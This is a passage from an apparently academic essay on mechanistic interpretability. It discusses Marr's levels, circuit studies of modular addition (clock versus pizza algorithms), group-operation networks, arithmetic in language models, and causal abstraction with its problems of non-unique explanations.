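Under Premise 1, an explanation must state what a system computes and why, and no amount of detail about the system's parts can meet that requirement. Piccinini and Craver oppose this separation. Psychologists often explain a capacity by *functional analysis*, which divides it into simpler capacities. For example, choosing the right name can be divided into finding the repeated name, ruling it out and giving the other. In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Piccinini and Craver argue that such an analysis is a mechanism sketch, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers add the missing structure. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short account of the joint work, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is not independent of neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

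If Piccinini and Craver are right, a complete account of a network's mechanism already includes what the network computes. This weakens the contrast behind premise 1, but circuit researchers must still name functions, since an account without them would be incomplete by Piccinini and Craver's own standard. Their view also leaves mostly unanswered the question of why the network computes what it does. One can divide copying into ever smaller steps, and match each step to an attention head, without learning that phrases recur in text.

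Other philosophers have attacked the argument itself. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses are by appealing to what such analyses ought to be. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three claims in their position: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are not distinct, that the first is a variety of the second, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Barberis treats both kinds of explanation as varieties of explanation by idealised models, and on this view they can have something in common without one being a defective version of the other.

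Daniel Weiskopf and Mazviita Chirimuuta go further, arguing that some explanations need no mapping to parts at all. For Weiskopf, a psychological model can explain a capacity even if its components don't correspond to separate pieces of the brain. This raises the question of what to do when a psychological model and a neural one imply different causal structures. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* leaves open how much the two may differ. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues associate Chirimuuta and other philosophers with the view that one can explain something by placing it in a *universality class*, a group of systems that behave alike although their details differ.

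Comparing the owl and the gerbil suggests how an explanation could leave out a system's parts. Whatever their neurons do, sound takes longer to reach the farther ear, so both animals can use arrival times to locate it. Similarly, phrases recur in text, so copying is useful to any model that predicts text, whether or not it has attention heads. But these facts don't explain how a particular owl uses arrival times or how a particular model copies.

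*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* traces the dispute to the nature of tasks. If what makes something a task doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, then functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation. Language models seem to meet this condition, at least for their training task. The text determines which token comes next, and a transformer, another kind of network, or a person could try to predict it.

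So there is a good case for separating why a network does something from how it does it. But if there are several kinds of explanation, as Weiskopf and Chirimuuta believe, an account of how the network does it can be an explanation even if it leaves out why. Premise 1 would then be true of complete explanations of a capacity, but not of all explanations.

### Operations, contents and labels

Krakauer and colleagues' complaint about filler verbs provides a simple test of premise 2. "These heads are involved in choosing the name" states only an effect, while "these heads copy the name they attend to" describes an operation and what it operates on, and a further experiment could prove it wrong. Wang and colleagues made claims of the second kind about several classes of heads in GPT-2 small, and also tested the content of the signal that the name-mover heads receive.

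A catalogue of effects that ranked heads by how much damage removing them does might have placed the name-movers near the bottom, because other heads compensate for their loss. Premise 2 is therefore false of the best circuit papers, but it is true of many others, since Vilas and colleagues found that much of the field stops at locating components.

A description of what a component represents may be wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott recall a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern in a set of sentences. On a different set, it responded most to another kind of sentence instead.

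Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it, and many neuroscientists inferred that these cells enable the monkey to understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that these researchers mistook an interpretation for a result, because the experiments included no separate test of whether the monkey understood anything. A researcher who labels a feature "deception" because it is active on deceptive sentences risks the same mistake, and needs evidence from the model's behaviour that the label fits.

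### What complete access allows

An obvious reply to premise 3 is that neural networks are far more open to study than brains, because anyone with the weights can record and change any activation as often as they like. This access removes one obstacle to understanding, but it doesn't supply the hypotheses to test. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of simulation, and it did not lead them to the engineers' account.

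Researchers who study language models also have close control over what the system is computing, which Jonas and Kording lacked. They can write two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as whether a name occurs twice, and compare the activity on each. This is much like controlling the code that runs on the chip. The games Jonas and Kording used ran on a large part of the processor at once, so a failure could have come from almost anywhere in it.

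Interpretability researchers share another difficulty with neuroscientists. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a comment on the chip study, suggests that one could describe the processor module by module and then combine the descriptions, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are. Engineers chose a transformer's modules, such as its attention heads and MLP blocks, but a function the network learned may be spread across several modules, or several functions may share one.

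Premise 3 is also ambiguous about what it takes to "work out" a computation. If it means deducing the computation from measurements of the parts, the premise may well be true, and formal results address how far such measurements can single out one algorithm. But scientists rarely deduce their theories from data. They propose a theory and look for evidence against it, and a network's parts can provide plenty of such evidence. The layout of the owl's circuit supported Jeffress's procedure over its rivals in this way.

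Circuit researchers start from a model's behaviour as well as its parts. Wang and colleagues knew roughly what the model did before they patched anything, and the patching then helped to show which capacity produced that behaviour. Information about the parts can therefore correct an account of what a system computes.

Premise 3 is correct about the "why" half of Marr's computational level. No recording of an induction head includes the fact that text outside the model repeats itself. The weights bear traces of that fact because training on repetitive text produced them, but a head with the same weights would copy just as readily in a world where phrases never recurred, and it would then make predictions worse. People who study networks can often examine the relevant surroundings, as Aoyama and colleagues did with training data, while neuroscientists could hardly examine an animal's whole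 upbringing.

### Incomplete explanations and mere catalogues

People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from this argument. The strong conclusion is that a circuit description is a mere catalogue with no explanatory value. The weak one is that it is an incomplete explanation, which also needs an account of the task and the environment.

The premises support only the weak conclusion. If an explanation requires several things and a circuit description lacks one of them, it follows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the description explains nothing. Colaço and colleagues, who discuss whether artificial networks explain the visual system, recommend asking how much explanatory information a model gives rather than whether it explains. Neuroscientists explain how a nerve impulse arises by combining models of ion channels, equations for voltage, and descriptions of the chemical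 pathways that modify the channels, each of which provides part of the explanation.

To reach the strong conclusion, a critic must also assume that knowing the parts and their organisation adds nothing to our understanding of the capacity. Wang and colleagues provide evidence against this assumption, because they used their account of the circuit in GPT-2 small to predict errors that a mere catalogue of heads would have given them no reason to expect.

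The critics mostly stop short of the strong conclusion. Marr objected to studying *only* neurons, which he compared to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Krakauer and colleagues want careful work on behaviour to come before most work on neurons, and expect each to inform the other after that. Jonas and Kording regard knowing where a function is located as the very beginning of understanding. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to dismissing circuits altogether, but they mainly argue that the research has produced too little for the resources put into it, which could be true even if some circuits explain a little.

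The strong conclusion does fit one kind of study. If a paper lists 20 heads and how much accuracy drops when each is removed, that list is roughly the network equivalent of the chip's table of lesions. Even that list may help someone with a hypothesis, who could start looking among those heads for a copying or comparing operation. Wang and colleagues went well beyond a list and explained how GPT-2 small avoids a repeated name, but not why avoiding it is a good way to predict English prose. To find that out, someone would have to count how often writers repeat a name in such sentences, because patching the heads doesn't measure it.

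## Addition described at three levels

Researchers have almost completely described a few very small networks. The best known of these do *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, the answer is (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. At the computational level, this formula fully describes what the networks compute. There is little to add about why they compute it, since the experimenters chose the task and rewarded nothing else.

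Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on the task with p = 113. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign. Each number is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early on but reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a pattern called grokking. By then it must have had some method of adding, because a memorised table would not cover pairs outside the training set.

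### Adding by rotation

The method that Nanda and colleagues found turns numbers into angles, with the numbers from 0 to p − 1 spaced evenly around a circle. It adds a and b by rotating by a's angle and then by b's. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums wrap around at p automatically.

The network uses several such circles, one for each of a handful of frequencies k. On the circle for frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. At k = 1 the numbers go round once in their usual order. At k = 2 each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. The network stores the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) and not the angle itself, which means that it can't simply add two angles. It has to combine the coordinates, as two trigonometric identities allow:

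cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, it rotates back by c's angle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

If c is right, a + b − c is a multiple of p, the rotation ends where it began, and the cosine is 1. The final score adds up these cosines over the frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

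Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, with frequencies 1 and 2. The sum is 7, so the right answer is 2.

| c | a + b − c | Cosine for k = 1 | Cosine for k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would still score highest, with 1 against 0.31 for the next-best answer. But at p = 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. Its total over all five frequencies, weighted equally, is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

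### How the weights and neurons do it

The sines and cosines come from the embedding, the table of weights that turns each token into a list of numbers. Nanda and colleagues broke this table down into waves and found only six frequencies of any strength. The later parts of the network used five of them.

Multiplying the sines and cosines is harder, because most of a network's operations only add. Attention can multiply, since a head scales the value at each position by an attention weight that also depends on the input. The MLP does the remaining multiplication, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely followed a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. In the final step, the output weights, which depend almost entirely on ten directions in the space of MLP activity, two for each frequency, multiply the activity along those directions by cos(wc) and sin(wc).

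In the identity for cos(w(a + b)), the product of the cosines and the product of the sines have equal and opposite weights. The weights measured at frequency 14 were nearly so, at 44.6 and −43.6.

When Nanda and colleagues then removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network performed clearly worse, but removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Deleting the ten directions instead raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

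The cleaned-up version performed better than the network itself, whereas a description usually performs worse than the thing it describes, so what the formula leaves out is probably noise. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The explanation still has a gap in the middle, because it is not obvious how a neuron that only adds its inputs and sets negative totals to zero could produce a product of waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain this step. The later disagreements are largely about it.

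### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the rotation method the *clock* and reported that very similar networks use another method, which they called the *pizza*. They trained two kinds of transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every position the same weight, which removes the attention's ability to multiply.

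The pizza method also begins with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of rotating. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the required angle. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A network that replaces negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

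The midpoint of two neighbouring points lies near the edge of the circle, and the midpoint of two opposite points lies at the centre. The distance from the centre stays in the calculation as an extra factor:

score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Modulo 5, the sums 3 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The clock method gives this correct answer a score of 2 for both sums. The pizza method gives it a score of 2 for 1 + 1 but only 0.81 + 0.31 = 1.12 for 3 + 4. The correct answer still scores highest, since no other answer to 3 + 4 scores above 0. The two methods therefore compute the same function, but the size of the highest score shows which one a network is using.

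Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference a − b determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means the difference is irrelevant, as in the clock algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

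The pizza algorithm fails on a single circle when the two numbers lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With only one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

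Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually from fixed to ordinary. Networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock method, and wider networks switched later. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out most of those methods.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. They plotted the combined input to all the neurons that share a frequency, for every pair of numbers. The points should form a circle if attention has already added the angles, as in Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock, and fill a disc if it has only averaged. Both kinds of network produced discs, and so did the trained network that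 Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a clock. After examining hundreds of newly trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence against a clock algorithm that finishes its computation in the attention layer. It is weaker evidence against the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which the attention and MLP layers share the multiplication. A common first step also doesn't explain why the two networks' final scores depended so differently on a − b. Barez and colleagues still present trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered, and all sides of the dispute agree that the final scores roughly follow cos(w(a + b − c)).

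*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes the common method more abstractly, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to give exact conditions like these, so the network uses approximate ones. Each neuron is active for answers that lie close together on one frequency's circle, and only the right answer lies in the favoured region on every circle.

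On this account, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the paper reports this growth in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that match its factors.

The paper compares the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The number of algorithms then depends on how finely we describe the steps. Multiplying coordinates and taking absolute values are different operations, so a fine description yields two possible algorithms. A coarse description, "narrow the answer down on several circles and combine the results," covers both. Marr's scheme doesn't settle which description to use. The fine one predicts which pairs will be hard for a network, and the coarse one predicts how many circles the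 network will need.

### What each level predicts

Someone who knew only the function could predict the trained network's answer to every pair, including pairs outside the training set. Those predictions would mostly be wrong for the same network early in training. The function also gives no reason to expect 3 + 4 to be harder than 1 + 1.

The algorithm gives such a reason, and it also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. By both measures, the rotation method formed gradually between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs hardly moved during that period, so the outputs alone would not have revealed this gradual learning. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the training procedure, which penalises large weights,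 removed the memorised answers.

These measures work in hindsight, because the final frequencies must be known before anyone can look for them earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues report a more impressive success for a related theory, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. The theory predicted that a network could later lose its general method, and experiments confirmed this.

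Predicting the effects of damage requires a description of the implementation. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 44 neurons feed almost exclusively into the output for frequency 14. Removing them should weaken that frequency and barely affect the other four, but no one could identify those 44 neurons from the formula for the scores. The design of the attention layer is also part of the implementation, and Zhong and colleagues' experiments suggest that it influences which procedure a network learns.

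### Networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition is a simple example of a *group*, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the same set. One member changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, in which combining two members means doing one shuffle after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

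Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on such groups use a generalised form of rotation. The network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task but described neurons that respond to sets called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that move the second card to fourth place. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel out when the combined shuffle belongs to its set. Otherwise the neuron raises the scores of the shuffles outside the set, and the right answer ends up with the highest total score.

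In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in every network they examined, so the two observations were compatible. Neither account explained precisely how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices move a small set of points among themselves. In the most common case for five cards, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. Another family of matrices of the same size needs at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn the first family much more often, a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues.

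Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They reasoned that if we understand a network, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their program takes the weights and an explanation, builds the ideal network that the explanation describes, and calculates how far the real one could stray from it. For 45 of 100 networks, their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks turned out to deviate from the explanation. The coset account never yielded a guarantee above zero, although Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been too pessimistic in translating it into a proof.

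They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results again seemed to support that account. Intervention results that fit an explanation are therefore weaker evidence for it than they appear, even in a network small enough for a person to check every input.

Later attempts at unification have taken two directions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* conjectures that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, though its evidence comes from only two families, modular addition and shuffles. Other research tries to derive the learned structure from the training process. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) argues from first principles that networks learn a group's wave-like features one at a time, in order of importance. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group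 Composition* (2026) gives a theory of how training produces such features without anyone specifying them in advance. If these derivations hold up, they will explain why networks with different designs end up with similar parts.

### Addition in language models

A language model learns to add from text, among thousands of other things, and its sums don't wrap round. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total, and the other works out the last digit from 6 and 9. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, together they give 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

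Schoolchildren learn to add the units, carry and then add the tens, and the model describes this method when someone asks how it got the answer. The model's actual procedure would go wrong differently. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too low. Damage to the model's last-digit path should instead produce answers that are about the right size but have the wrong last digit. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a short news summary, notes that Anthropic's methods capture only part of the model's computation. The model may therefore use other paths as well.

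Two other studies reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines a scale for size with circles of several periods. They proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argued that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or pure memory. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result, and their combined effect usually favours the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues classified one neuron under two heuristics because it responds both to a pattern of final digits and to results between 4 and 6. The number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05".

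*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in these models as an open problem. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) starts from a known circuit in Llama-3-8B that is sufficient for adding three numbers. Finding the circuit had not shown what each component does, so the researchers had to work out the roles of ten components by hand before using it as a test case.

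Much of this research also covers only short numbers. Like earlier studies, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses sums whose numbers and answers are single tokens, because writing an answer in several tokens would involve other mechanisms. Llama has single tokens for most two- and three-digit numbers, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not. The circuits found this way may have little to do with how a model adds two ten-digit numbers.

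### Whether a set of heuristics is an algorithm

Marr's algorithmic level requires only a representation and a procedure, and a bag of heuristics has both. The neurons represent facts such as "the result ends in 5", each one raises or lowers the scores of certain answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. Even a memorized table of sums counts as a procedure by this definition. Taken literally, "arithmetic without algorithms" is therefore too strong. The more serious worry is that the shortest accurate description of the procedure may be as long as the list of neurons, in which case it would explain little more than the forward pass does.

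The length of the list doesn't settle this. A catalogue of the 433 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network, with the answers that activate each one, would also look like hundreds of unrelated rules of thumb. But one formula and five frequencies generate the entire catalogue, which makes it an algorithm in a more interesting sense. A language model's neuron for results ending in 5 might similarly be the peak of a wave that repeats every ten numbers, in which case the trigonometric and heuristic accounts could both be true of it. To find out, one could check whether the neuron's activity falls off gradually on either side of 5, and whether the neurons for other final digits show the same curve, shifted. If each neuron's curve has its own irregular shape, the model is probably just using a collection of separate heuristics.

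*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, in words or in computer code. If it used different neurons for each format, "the result ends in 5" would be too general a description of any of them.

A model can use parallel paths and still follow a single algorithm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a simple rule combines the sum's rough size with its last digit, so the two paths that compute them can be branches of one procedure, much like the circles in a network that adds modulo 113. It is harder to describe a model by a single algorithm when several mechanisms could each produce the answer alone. A model may have memorised 20 + 30 but still need to work out 36 + 59, or it may use both methods at once, in which case the stronger signal determines the answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators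 of Understanding in Large Language Models*, see such parallel mechanisms as a sign of how far these models are from human understanding.

An algorithmic description of such a model would have to specify when each mechanism prevails. Otherwise, a researcher could identify every heuristic correctly and still be unable to predict the model's answer when two heuristics support different answers.

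## Whether the algorithm can be identified from the parts

Researchers can inspect every weight of the networks that add on a clock face, yet they still disagree about whether those networks use the clock or the pizza algorithm. More experiments may settle that dispute. But several algorithms might fit the same weights and activations equally well, and then we could not determine which one a network uses even if we knew everything about its parts. Philosophers raised a more extreme version of this worry, about physical systems in general, long before language models existed.

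### When everything implements everything

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam, among others, gave a simple account of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Each state of the system has to correspond to a state of the computation, and the system has to pass through its states in the matching order. In 1988 Putnam himself argued that these conditions are far too easy to meet, since almost any system would then implement almost any computation. John Searle made a similar case in 1992.

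Suppose a stone warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and then 13, while a traffic light turns from red to green, then amber, then red again. If we label the stone's four temperatures "red", "green", "amber" and "red", they match the light's sequence, so under the early account we could call the stone a traffic-light controller.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that these arguments treat each state as an undivided whole and hardly restrict how we may match states. David Chalmers replied that the states of a computation have parts, and that a system implements the computation only if it has corresponding parts with the same causal relations among them. Those relations cover what would have happened in other circumstances as well as what did happen. For example, a real controller may have a pedestrian button that would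 have turned the light red sooner if someone had pressed it, but the stone has no part that works this way.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's reply precise enough to test on a neural network. It treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. A map translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the map covers:

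translation of (network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after the translated intervention

We get the same result whether we change the network, run it and then translate, or translate the change first and then run the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. If the network adds a and b first and then adds c, as a person might, some location inside it should hold the partial sum a + b. To test a location, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, but replaces the activity at that location with its activity from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds a + b, the network should now add 4 + 5 to the original 3 and output 12.

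An output of 12 would not show which partial sum the network computes, however, because two other partial sums also predict 12. A swap from (4, 0, 9) distinguishes the three because each predicts a different output.

| What the location holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 7 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
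| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample and report the *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

A swap is a stricter test than showing that a location contains information about a + b, because it shows whether later parts of the network use that information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the weaker test to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage this, even though the pond does nothing with the word.

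*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes ablation, path patching and many other methods in the same terms, and places the algorithms that researchers test at Marr's algorithmic level. Real networks often fit such algorithms only partly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested the three partial sums on GPT-2 small, with numbers from 1 to 10. All three reached intermediate accuracy between layers 5 and 11, so the model did not simply move from one stage of a single procedure to the next.

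### How free the map may be

In the simplest form of causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. In one standard task, the network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. Geiger and others trained a network on this task and could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. They could separate the two comparisons after rotating a hidden layer's activation space, which means describing the same activity along different axes.

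Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore let researchers translate a network's activity into new variables before grouping them. What the network implements then depends on which translations we allow, and in their example circuit, a permissive choice leads to an odd result. One component records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses that record. A second component computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it.

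No part of this circuit compares the second pair separately, but the second pair matches exactly when the two components agree. We can therefore define a variable that records whether they agree, and with that variable the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. To change the first comparison without changing the second, an experimenter would have to rewire the component that computes the answer.

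Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If the map may be any invertible function of a layer's activity, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, given some further assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as one could list all finite strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
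- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Roughly, the activity in a layer can then serve as a label for the input. A complicated enough map can match each label to the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, it can set the layer's activity to a pattern that produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples.

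They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm whose single internal variable records whether the names come in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. With a flexible map, untrained Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model cannot, so the map must have supplied much of the solution.

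This is a serious problem for Chalmers's reply. Every swap tests what would happen if the network's internal state were different, and random networks passed these tests. Requiring a system to support counterfactuals therefore rules out trivial implementations only if we also restrict how we identify its parts.

### Restricting the map

Most researchers already restrict the maps to linear ones, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps were much more informative than more flexible ones. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map fitted almost perfectly before and after that point, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly along with the model's performance.

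Researchers also have a reason to expect linear maps to find the information a network uses, since later parts of the network can easily read information in that form. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn such a representation. Some store a sequence of symbols as patterns whose direction encodes the symbol and whose size encodes its position. A linear map would miss this, so the restriction to linear maps relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

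Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their preference for linear maps. Even the linear maps sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that those maps had learned part of the task too.

Testing a map on new cases is a better safeguard because it does not assume any particular form of representation. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map using some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. A map that has memorised what to do with "Mary" and "John" has not learned what to do with "Juana". Their flexible maps did pass tests on new sentences with familiar names, however, so the new cases have to differ from the old ones in whatever the map could have memorised, which here was the names.

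### Many explanations of a tiny network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used the strictest kind of map, which assigns variables to groups of neurons without any rotation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

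The network was small enough to test every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. Each neuron in a circuit was then labelled with a logical operation consistent with its activity. On average, a circuit allowed about 536 complete sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that passed every swap. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

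The network has only two inputs, each either true or false, so apart from some added noise, two explanations could differ in only four cases. When Méloux and colleagues made the task harder by training networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, as one might expect, but only until they reached four functions. After that it stayed about the same.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

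Nobody can count the explanations of a language model in this way. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone can form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Méloux and colleagues claim that an exhaustive search is intractable in complex models, citing work by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham on the computational complexity of finding circuits. They suggest that this difficulty may fundamentally limit what interpretability research can achieve.

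A network could have exactly one correct circuit that takes too much computation to find, so the difficulty of the search is a separate problem from a lack of uniqueness. But the two problems make each other worse, because researchers have to use shortcuts that return one circuit, and they can't check how many others would have passed the same tests.

### Many circuits in language models

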